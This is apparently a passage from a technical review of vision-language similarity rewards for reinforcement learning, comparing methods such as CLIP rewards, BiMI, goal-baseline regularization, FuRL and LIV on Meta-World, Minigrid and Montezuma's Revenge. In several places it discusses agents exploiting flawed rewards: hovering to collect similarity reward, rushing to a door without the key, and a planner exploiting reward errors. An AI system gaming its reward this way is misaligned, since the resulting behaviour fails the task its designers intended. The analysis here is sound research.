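*VLP* (2025) also shows that similarity can be useful with recorded data. It used similarity scores to rank recorded behaviours in a Meta-World button-pressing task, then trained a policy on the rankings without further interaction with the environment. It reports success rates averaged over five runs.

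| Source of the rankings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.9% |
| LIV | 61.7% |
| CLIP reward for the humanoid, no regularization | 72.8% |
| CLIP reward for the humanoid, full regularization | 44.2% |
| S3D video score | 56.4% |
| VLP, trained on 45 other Meta-World tasks | 90.1% |

With no regularization, the humanoid reward is mathematically the same as ordinary cosine similarity. The difference of about 10 points from the first row must therefore come from something else, such as the encoder, the implementation or chance. Gaps of that size between the untrained methods are weak evidence that one is better than another, but the trained model's lead is larger.

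Fu and colleagues had no success with the similarity reward on a related task, pressing a button from above. Their agents had to discover how to press the button, while the recordings probably already showed the arm pressing it. Repeating the experiment with random rankings would show how much of the 62.9 per cent is due to CLIP and how much to the recordings.

### Adding similarity to the task reward

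Fu and colleagues also added similarity, with a weight of 0.05, to the sparse task reward. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a successful policy.

| MT10 task | Task reward alone | Task reward + CLIP | Task reward + LIV | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a door | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Close a drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
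| Open a drawer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick and place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push a puck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a position | 60 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Close a window | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Open a window | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 37 | 38 | 28 | 0 |

CLIP made no measurable difference to the average. With five runs on each of ten tasks, one percentage point in the average is half a run. The 50 per cent entry for opening a door must also be wrong or come from a different number of runs, because Fu and colleagues explain that each run scores either 0 or 100 per cent, and five such runs can't average 50. If the correct figure is 40 or 60, the average for the task reward alone is 36 or 38.

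LIV succeeded in 14 of 50 runs, compared with about 18 for the task reward alone, and did worse mainly on opening the door and the window. The difference could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues see it as a sign that inaccurate rewards trap the agent. The arm that stopped far from the door supports this interpretation, but the averages alone don't establish it.

The agents were probably trapped because they never found a first success, not because of the incentive to hover described earlier. Until they succeed once, the task reward is the same everywhere, so only the similarity reward can draw them to one place over another. Hovering would not be worthwhile in these experiments because Fu and colleagues subtracted 1 from the task reward. Each step without success therefore gave a task reward of −1, which a similarity bonus of about 0.01 per step can't offset.

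The zero scores on peg insertion are weak evidence of whether similarity is precise enough for the final few millimetres. Agents trained on the task reward alone also scored 0, and so did agents trained with Fu and colleagues' corrected reward. The arm must grasp the peg and carry it to the hole before the reward's precision there can be tested, and Fu and colleagues blame the failures on the difficulty of learning these earlier steps from a sparse reward.

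### Why the humanoid succeeded and the arm failed

The experiments with the humanoid and the arm differ in several ways that favour the humanoid.

| | Humanoid poses | MT10, similarity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ViT-bigG-14 | Size not named |
| Images | More realistic colours, chosen camera | No such changes described |
| Text | Describes the finished pose | Gives a command |
| Training | 10 million steps | 1 million steps |
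| Policy tested | Highest CLIP reward in four runs | Last policy of each of five runs |
| Result | 5 of 8 poses at 100% | 0 of 10 tasks |

The encoder is the most important unknown. Fu and colleagues don't give the size of their CLIP model, and they may not have used CLIP for the similarity-only agents. They say that LIV is their default model and that they took the files for both LIV and CLIP from LIV's code. They probably didn't use ViT-bigG-14, which comes from OpenCLIP, a separate project. If they used a smaller encoder, its failure on MT10 would be consistent with what Rocamonde and colleagues found for kneeling.

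The wording of the instruction may also have hurt the arm's performance, because "Reach a goal position" doesn't name anything a camera can see. In a separate test on two tasks, Fu and colleagues found that more detailed instructions, such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer", could speed up learning. The phrases that worked with S3D also named colours.

But the tasks differ in a way that better wording wouldn't change. The humanoid's body fills much of the picture, its posture is the goal, and the agent controls it directly. In a Meta-World image the arm is also prominent, but the goal is usually to move something else, such as a door. The agent can change the image a great deal by moving the arm, so it can easily raise the similarity without touching the door.

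### Will larger encoders solve the problem?

Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger and more capable models to overcome most of the limitations they found. They conclude from the kneeling results that these rewards are "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough".

Fu and colleagues agree that a larger model can reduce the error, but they doubt that it would remove the error entirely, because a zero-shot model hasn't trained on images of the specific robot and task. Their MT10 results don't test this claim, since they didn't vary the encoder's size. The results do show that an agent can fail on easy tasks with an off-the-shelf encoder.

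An agent can still learn from a reward that contains errors if they are small enough for the task. ViT-bigG-14's scores for kneeling and non-kneeling images were imperfect, and the agent still learned to kneel. Rocamonde and colleagues' conclusions about kneeling are therefore compatible with Fu and colleagues' conclusions about tasks that depend on smaller differences. The humanoid results also suggest this, because the success rate for crossed arms remained at 0 per cent with the same encoder.

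The trend for kneeling may not extend to inserting a peg. A larger encoder with the same input size receives no more pixels of the hole. Even a perfect encoder can only reward what the text specifies, and "insert the peg" doesn't specify how hard the robot may press. Rocamonde and colleagues accept that underspecified text will remain a problem and recommend independent monitoring of trained agents.

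Recent work has done little to settle the question. Zhang and colleagues used the small ViT-B/32, and the trained model in *VLP* is based on ViT-B/16, which is also small. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) compares its method with five others on 12 Meta-World tasks, but all five use models trained to judge robot progress rather than plain CLIP similarity.

The obvious test is to run MT10 with ViT-bigG-14 or a newer large encoder, using descriptions of the finished state and more realistic images, but no one appears to have published this experiment. If larger encoders help, the drawer and window tasks will probably improve well before peg insertion, because success in those tasks is easier to see.

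## Filters that leave the encoder unchanged

One way to handle unreliable scores is to leave the encoder unchanged and filter the scores before the agent receives them. A filter might ignore low scores, average scores over time or give them less weight in the total reward. Filtering takes far less compute than retraining the encoder and needs few or no labelled images from the task.

If CLIP gives a jammed peg and a fully inserted peg the same score, a filter that works only on the score will give them the same reward. To distinguish them, the filter needs other information, such as a second sentence, a second camera or the task reward.

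### Adding errors to a correct reward

Huang and colleagues tested whether false negatives or false positives do more damage by adding each to a correct reward computed from the game's internal state. In the false-negative version, they removed a given percentage of the correct rewards. In the false-positive version, they kept every correct reward and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at some wrong locations, covering the same percentage of the map. The agents with false positives finished training with lower scores.

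However, the two versions don't contain equal amounts of error. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 point each. Removing 10 per cent of the correct rewards takes away 1 point. Adding a false reward of 0.1 to 10 per cent of the locations adds 10 points, as much as all the subgoals combined. The experiment therefore compares a few missing rewards with many small false ones. That may still be the more realistic comparison for CLIP, since a robot can fail in many more ways than it can succeed.

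A second experiment used Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the agent must fetch a key and leave through a door. The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and most also received a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The second column shows how much reward the agents collected throughout training, so faster learning gives a higher number.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Area under the reward curve | Runs that reached the goal |
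|---|---|---|
| None | All failed | 0% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus + correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus + small rewards anywhere near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus + instruction rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The case in the fifth row is the closest to a coarse similarity reward. The agent received a small reward for being within a set distance of a target, even while falling off a cliff beside it. A CLIP reward that gives the same score to a peg in the hole and one a few millimetres away would have a similar flaw. In the last row, agents kept heading for the door without the key because they were rewarded for walking to it whether or not they had completed the earlier steps.

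Huang and colleagues treat the run with only the novelty bonus as a case where every instruction reward is missing. Since it did better than either run with false positives, they conclude that false positives are worse than false negatives. That conclusion holds only because the novelty bonus was enough to find the goal. Without the bonus, correct instruction rewards raised the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent, so losing all of them would bring it back to 0. On a robot task where similarity is the only reward, false negatives could be just as harmful.

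Even when the instruction rewards were correct, agents with only those rewards learned more slowly than agents with only the novelty bonus. This was because the novelty-bonus agents discovered that they could jump straight to a rope, while the instructions described a longer route by a ladder and a conveyor belt.

### Learned rewards compared with a novelty reward

Huang and colleagues also trained agents on rewards from actual encoders and compared them with agents trained with DEIR, which rewards only novelty. They scored agents by combining their success rates on the individual instructions. On average across Montezuma's Revenge, Minigrid and Crafter, Pixl2R agents scored 49 per cent lower than DEIR agents, and ELLM- agents scored 41 per cent lower.

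The learned rewards didn't beat PPO with no added reward in any of the three games. In Minigrid, PPO scored 24.9, compared with 12.4 for Pixl2R and 19.4 for ELLM-. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents collected similarity rewards over large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs.

Some of the shortfall in Crafter came from the instructions. The agents followed a fixed list of them for finding a diamond, and the list didn't cover zombie attacks. Even an encoder that scored every instruction correctly would have rewarded the wrong behaviour during an attack.

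The experiments used games and grid navigation rather than manipulation tasks. The encoders were fine-tuned, not zero-shot, and the experiments with added errors used no encoder. The results are good evidence that false rewards can overwhelm an agent, but they don't measure how often CLIP gives false rewards to a robot arm.

### How BiMI works

Huang and colleagues propose BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), a filter for false positives. It requires a set of recordings known to match their instructions. For an insertion task, these might show fully inserted pegs.

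The first step is to score the known matches and choose a threshold that about 90 per cent of them pass. With 100 matches, this is roughly the tenth-lowest score. During training, behaviour that scores below the threshold receives no reward.

The second step replaces the graded score with a single reward. The original reward models kept giving reward for an instruction until its total reached 2, so an agent in a wrong position that scored 0.5 per step could collect the full amount in four steps. BiMI gives a reward of at most 1, once, and then moves on to the next instruction, so the agent can no longer accumulate reward by hovering. However, if the score passes the threshold by mistake, the agent also loses the chance to earn a reward for actually carrying out that instruction.

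The third step reduces the reward for instructions that seem to succeed too often. With c for the similarity between the recent frames v and the instruction l, and q for the threshold, the reward is

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[c(v,l) \ge q] - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

The bold 1 equals 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The deduction p(l) is the share of time steps at which the instruction's score passed the threshold under the previous version of the policy. The reward for passing is therefore 0.98 for an instruction that passed at 2 per cent of steps and 0.40 for one that passed at 60 per cent.

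The idea comes from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If "climb the ladder" passes the threshold almost regardless of what the agent does, a pass reveals little about whether the agent climbed it. The formula simplifies the usual definition by leaving out the logarithms, which makes training more stable.

The paper is inconsistent about how it calculates the threshold. Its pseudocode takes the 90th percentile of the matching scores, which only about 10 per cent of true matches would pass. According to the text, at least 90 per cent will pass, which requires the 10th percentile. The fine-tuned models recognised 95 to 98 per cent of true matches in tests, so the experiments probably used the lower threshold.

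The 90 per cent figure also doesn't measure false positives, because the calibration set contains no failures. Suppose the scores of inserted pegs average 0.260 and those of jammed pegs 0.255, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. With a threshold of about 0.247, 90 per cent of inserted pegs pass, but so do 78 per cent of jammed pegs. Raising the threshold until only 10 per cent of jammed pegs pass would exclude 78 per cent of inserted ones. The deduction doesn't help, since it lowers the reward for both by the same amount.

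### What BiMI achieved

The table gives the scores for Pixl2R, with plain PPO and DEIR for comparison.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, threshold and single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R + DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
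| Pixl2R with full BiMI + DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid. It raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge by 0.020, slightly less than the reported spread of 0.022 between runs, and lowered it in Crafter by 15 per cent. BiMI also raised ELLM-'s score by 74 per cent in Minigrid and 4 per cent in Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered it by 12 per cent in Crafter. Huang and colleagues report an overall improvement of 67 per cent for Pixl2R, but nearly all of it comes from Minigrid.

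In Crafter, the deduction caused the drop in score, since the threshold and one-time reward had raised it. An agent in Crafter has to drink water repeatedly to survive, but BiMI treats this frequent success as a sign of an unreliable reward. A robot could have the same problem if it inserts a peg early in each episode and leaves it there. The image would then pass the threshold at most of the remaining steps, and the deduction could reduce the reward for a task the robot has learned well.

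BiMI was more useful in combination with DEIR. In Minigrid, adding unfiltered Pixl2R rewards to DEIR cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3, and filtering them with BiMI raised it to 57.7, which is hardly better than DEIR alone. The combination scored 53 per cent above DEIR in Montezuma's Revenge but remained well below plain PPO in Crafter.

### Comparing the image with a second sentence

Rocamonde and colleagues tested a correction called goal-baseline regularization on MountainCar and the humanoid. It adds information through a second text prompt, the baseline, which was "a humanoid robot" for the kneeling task.

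Let **g**, **b** and **s** be the vectors for the goal text, the baseline text and the image, each scaled to length 1. Draw the line through **g** and **b**, and let **p** be the point on it closest to **s**. The reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathbf{p} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \big\rVert^2$$

The strength α ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity. Because the step from **s** to **p** is perpendicular to the line, one can split the squared distance into two parts:

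$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2 \lVert \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{p} \rVert^2$$

The first part measures how far the image is from the goal along the line, and the second measures how far it is from the line. Increasing α shrinks only the second part.

In a three-dimensional example, **g** = (0.28, 0.96, 0) and **b** = (−0.28, 0.96, 0). The line runs along the first coordinate, which represents kneeling. The third coordinate represents the floor pattern. One image shows a robot kneeling on an unusual floor, and the other shows a robot standing on an ordinary one.

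| Image | Vector | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, unusual floor | (0.28, 0.768, 0.576) | 0.816 | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| Standing, ordinary floor | (−0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.843 |

The encoder represents the kneeling, but the floor has a larger effect on ordinary similarity, so the standing robot scores higher. With α at 0.5, the kneeling robot scores higher.

The same operation can remove a detail that matters. If the third coordinate represented the tilt of a peg, full regularization would give a tilted peg and a straight one the same reward. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the direction between the two texts may not capture everything relevant. They found that most intermediate regularization strengths worked better than 0 or 1.

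At any regularization strength α, the reward depends only on the image's similarity to the goal text and its similarity to the baseline text. Regularization can therefore separate two images that match the goal text equally well, but only if they match the baseline text differently. This seriously limits its use for distinctions such as left and right, where Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that similarity with captions did no better than chance.

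The measured benefit is mostly a lower EPIC distance on the kneeling images, with the largest drops for the small encoders. The agent trained with the largest encoder already knelt in every episode without regularization, so its success rate couldn't improve.

On the three poses that had gone badly, a strength of 0.2 made little difference, and 0.4 and 0.6 made the results worse. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that the method may help small encoders more than large ones, or that it improved the reward too little to affect training. The method didn't help on Meta-World either.

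*RMTL* (2026) extends the method to robot manipulation. It divides a long task into short stages, called micro-tasks, gives each its own prompt, and combines the scores from several camera views. The encoder stays frozen, and the environment provides no task reward. Separate prompts should help the reward track one change at a time. They can't help with a change that the encoder doesn't represent, but an extra camera can supply new information, such as a tilt hidden from the first camera. Averaging the scores of two views would halve the tilt's effect on the reward if only one view showed it.

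### Smoothing, gating and ensembles

*MARVL* (2026), a paper on manipulation, also compares three filters that suppress sudden jumps in the score. An exponential moving average mixes each new score with the average so far. A Kalman filter predicts the next score from a model of how the score should change, then corrects the prediction using the new score. A confidence threshold, the method *MARVL* adopts, gives the reward only when the score rises clearly above its usual noise.

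All three filters suppressed false activations and eventually let the agents learn. The moving average sometimes responded slowly to sudden progress, and the Kalman filter was sensitive to its settings and less consistent across tasks. With the confidence threshold, agents learned at a more even rate, and the reward kept its sharp changes.

The delay from averaging could be a particular problem in insertion, where contact events are short. Suppose each update keeps 90 per cent of the old average and takes 10 per cent from the new score. If a peg catches on the rim for three steps and its score drops, the average falls by only 27 per cent of that drop before the peg comes free. When the peg slides in, the average takes ten steps to rise by 65 per cent of the increase in score.

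Averaging also works best on errors that change from frame to frame. If CLIP scores a jammed peg 0.01 too high for as long as it stays jammed, the average will soon be 0.01 too high. A confidence threshold can fail because training tends to find the states that CLIP overestimates most, and their high scores pass the threshold.

*RARM* (2026) combines confidence gating with a reward for changes in estimated progress. Its experiments on simulated manipulation include a simpler version that rewards the robot at every step for its similarity to a reference recording. Rewarding changes removes much of the incentive to hover, since staying still brings no progress. But if the estimate is higher for a jammed peg than for an aligned one, the robot still gains reward by jamming the peg. The comparison uses a recording as its reference, so it doesn't test rewards based on a sentence.

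Averaging the scores of several encoders (an ensemble) helps to the extent that the encoders make different errors. If five encoders each have errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.0045. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 0.0092, hardly better than a single encoder. CLIP-type models have similar training data and objectives, so they probably share many errors. Disagreement between them could indicate an unreliable score, but it would not reveal errors they share.

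### How much weight to give the similarity

If the environment provides a success signal, designers can limit the damage from a poor similarity reward by giving it a small weight, such as the 0.05 that Fu and colleagues use. In their tests on opening a drawer and pressing a button, with the goal in a different position each time, large weights usually did badly.

A small weight offers less protection before the first success, when only the similarity distinguishes one action from another. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm used in these experiments, can adjust how strongly it favours random actions to match the scale of the reward. In principle, it would then prefer the same actions whether the similarity is multiplied by 0.05 or 0.1. This may be why agents given LIV's score at a weight of 0.05 still failed to open the door.

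Fu and colleagues address this with a second agent, which learns only from the task reward. At the start of each episode, the program picks a turn length of 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and the two agents take turns controlling the arm. Both learn from the same shared recordings. If the similarity reward has led the first agent to a useless position, the second may move the arm away and find the goal.

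Taking turns raised the average success rate on the ten Meta-World tasks from 28 to 54 per cent, without changing the encoder or its scores. Agents trained on the task reward alone reached 37 per cent. Success at door opening rose from 0 to 80 per cent and at button pressing from 0 to 60, but peg insertion stayed at 0. When the goals changed position between episodes, the method reached 57.4 per cent, compared with 49.8 for the task reward alone. Some of the gain may come from two agents exploring in more varied ways than one. Training a pair without any similarity reward would help to measure this effect.

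One can also reduce the weight during training. In Cheng and colleagues' framework, gradually raising λ from 0 to 1 phases out the heuristic, so the agent finishes training on the original problem. Huang and colleagues point out that λ stayed fixed in four of the five original test environments, yet the agents still learned faster than without the heuristic. They consider the reason an open question. Phasing out the similarity removes its errors from the final objective, but the agent still needs a task reward from which it can learn the last few millimetres of a manipulation.

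### Using similarity only for pretraining

*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces LAMP, a method that uses the language reward only in pretraining, to teach an agent a range of behaviours. The agent then learns its final task from a conventional task reward.

LAMP uses a frozen R3M model rather than CLIP. R3M was trained on first-person videos of people, paired with written descriptions of what they were doing. It takes the first image of an episode, the current image and an instruction, and estimates how well the instruction explains the change between the two images. Adeniji and colleagues chose R3M because its training covers progress over time, but its scores still fluctuated heavily during expert episodes, as did those of two alternatives. They judged that training directly on such a reward was unlikely to work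 reliably.

For pretraining, they built simulated scenes with varied objects and realistic textures on the table, walls and floor. ChatGPT wrote instructions in many styles, such as "move the mug" and "the mug is moved". In each episode, the agent received one instruction and the reward

$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{novelty}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{language}}$$

The novelty part rewards the agent for reaching situations whose outcomes its model of the world can't yet predict well. The language part steers the agent towards handling objects. A wrong score does limited harm at this stage, because the agent only has to learn behaviours that may be useful later.

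They then trained the agent on tasks from RLBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks, using hand-written rewards based on the simulator's exact state. Over three runs per task, LAMP consistently learned faster than an agent without pretraining, and it matched or beat one pretrained on novelty alone. The language reward may have directed exploration towards useful objects, but Adeniji and colleagues also suggest that practising many instructions may have helped the agent adapt to a new reward.

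LAMP avoids the encoder's limits because its final reward doesn't use the encoder. The simulator's measurements can distinguish a jammed peg from an inserted one even if R3M can't. But someone has to write that reward, and similarity rewards were supposed to save that work. The experiments also kept the gripper at a fixed angle and included only tasks that could be solved that way, so they don't cover insertions where the robot has to correct a tilt.

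## Retraining the reward on robot data

Retraining changes how the score is computed, so unlike a filter, it can separate two images that originally had the same score. One can update the encoder's weights or leave them frozen and train small networks on top. Both approaches need data from the robot or the task, so the reward is no longer fully zero-shot.

### FuRL's ranking loss

Fu and colleagues' method, FuRL, keeps the encoder frozen and adds one small two-layer network on top of the image vector and another on top of the text vector. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two networks' outputs. Both networks train on the agent's episodes while the agent learns, and the task reward shows which episodes succeeded.

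The training loss compares two images at a time:

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; r(o_{\text{worse}}) - r(o_{\text{better}}) + \delta\big)$$

Here r is the similarity reward and δ is a margin, which Fu and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss is zero when the better image's reward exceeds the other's by at least δ.

FuRL ranks any image from a successful episode above any image from a failed one. Within a successful episode, it also ranks each image above the one ten frames earlier, on the assumption that the robot has come closer to success. The scores below are invented.

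| Pair | Worse image | Better image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and successful episode, before training | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| The same pair, partway through training | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| The same pair, later in training | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Frames 40 and 50 of a successful episode | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The last pair is already in the right order, but its gap of 0.05 is too small. The margin forces the networks to spread out scores that originally differed by a few hundredths. The scores can't meet the margin everywhere in a long episode, because a cosine can rise by at most 2, and a rise of 0.1 every ten frames would reach that limit in 200 frames.

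Labelling whole episodes is crude because every image takes the label of its episode. The opening image of a successful episode counts as better than an image of a peg touching the rim in a failed one, even though the robot has got further in the second image. Failed episodes start with much the same opening image, so training pushes its score both up and down, and the effects partly cancel. The image of the peg at the rim keeps a high score only if successful episodes contain similar images.

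The networks can magnify a small but consistent difference between two frozen vectors, but not one that the encoder has dropped.

Each pair of networks trains on one task with one instruction, so the text network's output is the same for every image, and FuRL in effect learns a score for images of that task. In a test on two tasks, replacing the instruction with "None" usually made learning worse, so the wording still has some influence. Fu and colleagues suggest that a misleading instruction makes the agent more likely to get stuck before its first success.

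### Learning before the first success

Until an episode succeeds, the ranking loss has no successful images to use, so FuRL can rank images from failed episodes by comparing them to a picture of the goal. It measures the straight-line distance from each image's frozen vector to the goal picture's vector. One image counts as better than another if its vector is closer by more than 0.2.

These distances come from the uncorrected encoder, so its errors carry over into the new reward. For example, an arm in its final pose beside a closed door could rank above an arm that has just reached the handle. Fu and colleagues also used one fixed goal picture per task, even when the goal moved between episodes.

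FuRL also uses a second agent, which learns only from the task reward and takes turns controlling the arm with the agent trained with similarity. Once their shared recordings contain 2,500 frames from successful episodes, the agent trained with similarity acts alone.

### Results on MT10

The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a successful policy, with five runs per task. All four methods received the task reward, and the first three used LIV.

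| MT10 task | Turn-taking only | FuRL without goal picture | FuRL | FuRL with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Open a door | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Close a drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick and place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push a puck | 0 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
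| Close a window | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a window | 80 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Average | 54 | 70 | 76 | 70 |

Agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 37 per cent, so FuRL roughly doubled the success rate. Much of the gain came from exploration. LIV's uncorrected score gave a success rate of 28 per cent. Turn-taking added 26 percentage points, the trained networks another 16 and the goal picture 6. That last gain amounts to three runs out of fifty and could be chance.

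Training the networks mattered more than adding them, since networks with fixed random weights averaged 24 per cent. Turn-taking was essential on tasks where exploration was harder. Without it, FuRL failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door.

Fu and colleagues also tried FuRL without the pretrained representation. It did worse than the full method but better than the task reward alone, so part of the benefit comes from ranking images by success, regardless of what the encoder learned about language. The choice of pretrained model made little difference. With CLIP, FuRL raised the average from 38 to 70 per cent, three runs short of the result with LIV.

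When the goal changed position between episodes, FuRL averaged 64.6 per cent success, compared with 57.4 for turn-taking and 49.8 for the task reward alone. Nearly half of FuRL's lead over turn-taking came from opening the drawer, where it succeeded 84 per cent of the time and turn-taking 50 per cent. FuRL's success rate at pushing the puck was only 6 per cent, down from 80 per cent with fixed goals.

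### Why peg insertion stayed at zero

No method succeeded at peg insertion or pick-and-place. Fu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to sparse rewards, which give no credit for completing only some of a task's steps.

It also means the networks never received their main training. If the agent never inserts a peg, the ranking loss has no successful episodes to use, so the networks learn only from distances to the goal picture.

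The reward's coarseness probably also contributes to the failure, in the steps before the peg reaches the hole. If the score rose clearly when the gripper closed on the peg and again when it lifted the peg, the agent wouldn't have to find the whole sequence by chance. The similarity reward evidently didn't give enough guidance at these steps.

The pushing task may also show a problem with small objects. An expert policy grasps the cylinder and carries it to the goal, whereas the FuRL agent shoved it. Fu and colleagues note that the arm sometimes hides the cylinder or the goal from the camera, which makes the image less informative when the goal moves. But a shoved cylinder can also fall over and roll away, so the poor result with moving goals isn't entirely due to the reward.

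Starting some episodes with the peg already in the gripper, just above the hole, would help separate the two explanations. The agent would then only have to insert the peg, and it might succeed by accident often enough to train the networks.

### Captions made from CLIP's heatmaps

Two years before FuRL, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, retrained CLIP itself to recognise spatial relations. They had found that the original model's score for "yellow object close to a blue object" rose as the objects approached each other but fell for the closest pair. CLIP was better at finding the individual objects, so they used it to do that and generated training data from the results.

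A robot arm moves at random in a simulator while cameras record the scene. The user supplies the names of the objects, such as "red block". For each name, Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the image regions that contribute most to the match between image and name, and the brightest point serves as the object's position.

Hand-written rules then turn the positions into captions. For "on the left of", one object's horizontal coordinate must be smaller than the other's. For "on top of", the objects must be nearly aligned horizontally, with one above the other by no more than a set distance. For "inside of", their positions must be very close together in a view tilted 45 degrees downwards. "In front of" and "behind" require another camera at the side.

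Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained the model on these images and captions with CLIP's usual matching loss. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the goal text scores higher than all the negative texts, and 0 otherwise.

The retrained reward was tested on pushing one puck close to another, stacking two blocks, and placing one block to the right of another. Over three runs per task, agents learned as well with it as with a reward computed from the objects' true positions. The original CLIP score failed on all three tasks.

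Retraining therefore worked for relations such as "right of", which CLIP-type models handle badly in ordinary photographs. But the scenes were much simpler, with a few brightly coloured objects and known camera views, and "right of" is easier to learn for two blocks on one table than in general.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues also trained a single policy to imitate agents from 18 tasks involving red, green and yellow blocks. They tested it on 18 new tasks that included a blue block, which was absent from the training tasks. Each episode lasted 100 time steps, and the policy earned one point for every step in which the blocks were in the goal arrangement. It averaged 22.4 points per episode on the new tasks and 29.9 on the training tasks. A policy given no instruction averaged 14.8 on the new tasks.

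The method needs no demonstrations, goal images or success signal from the environment, but the user must name the objects in advance, set up suitable cameras and write a rule for each relation.

The captions are also only as accurate as the heatmaps, which come from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. That layer divides a 224-pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid, as coarse as the patches of ViT-B/32. Even with interpolation between cells, the heatmap is a poor guide to whether a peg is aligned to within a millimetre. The rules also ignore orientation, so a tilted peg and a straight one at the same point receive the same caption. Mahmoudieh and colleagues leave object poses, and states such as a closed door, to future work.

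### Learning from the order of video frames

FuRL builds on LIV, a model from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023). They started with CLIP's weights and continued training on EpicKitchen, a set of 90,000 captioned video segments of people working in kitchens.

Their loss has two parts. One is CLIP's matching loss, applied to the last frame of each clip and its caption. The other uses the order of the frames. With S for an image's cosine similarity to the last frame, divided by 1 − γ, it penalises the model most when

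$$S(o_t) + 1 > \gamma\, S(o_{t+1})$$

This makes the similarity behave like an estimate of the return in a task where every step has a reward of -1. A frame's score must be low enough relative to the next frame's to account for the step between them. Another term raises the scores of the first frames, so the condition can't be met just by lowering every early score.

For a new robot, Ma and colleagues fine-tune the whole model with the same loss on captioned recordings. The reward at each step is the change in similarity to the instruction, so the robot gets no reward for hovering in one place.

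They tested the rewards through planning instead of reinforcement learning. In a Meta-World scene with a drawer, a tap and two mugs, the planner generated 200 sequences of 20 actions, a video model predicted the results, and the planner used the reward to choose a sequence. In FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen, the planner could try out actions in the simulator itself. The table gives success rates in per cent.

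| Reward model | FrankaKitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no robot data | 0 | 18.2 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2 | 30.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| LIV, no robot data | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| LIV, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| LOREL, trained only on robot data | 9.6 | 47.9 |

Robot data helped more than kitchen videos of people. CLIP fine-tuned on robot data did better in both environments than LIV did without robot data. On Meta-World, LOREL, a classifier with no image-text pretraining, did about as well as the fine-tuned CLIP. Pretraining seems to have mattered more in FrankaKitchen, which had only 250 demonstrations.

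Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss, which ignores the earlier frames of a video, moved the final frame's vector very close to the instruction's vector but left the earlier frames' scores uneven. Fine-tuning with LIV's loss produced scores that rose almost linearly over the demonstrations.

Ma and colleagues tested whether each reward depended on the requested task by running the planner in FrankaKitchen with random instructions. With the fine-tuned LIV, the success rate fell from 20 per cent to 0, as it should. With R3M, which LAMP uses for pretraining, it rose from 8.8 to 12.1 per cent. They concluded that R3M was rewarding any large visual change, regardless of the instruction.

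They also ran the Meta-World planner for three rounds of optimisation instead of one. Success with the original CLIP fell from 18.2 to 14.7 per cent, while success with the fine-tuned LIV rose from 55.2 to 57.8. They took CLIP's fall as a sign that a stronger planner exploits errors in the reward. Theory predicts such exploitation, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the fall is smaller than the reported spread of 4.4 points.

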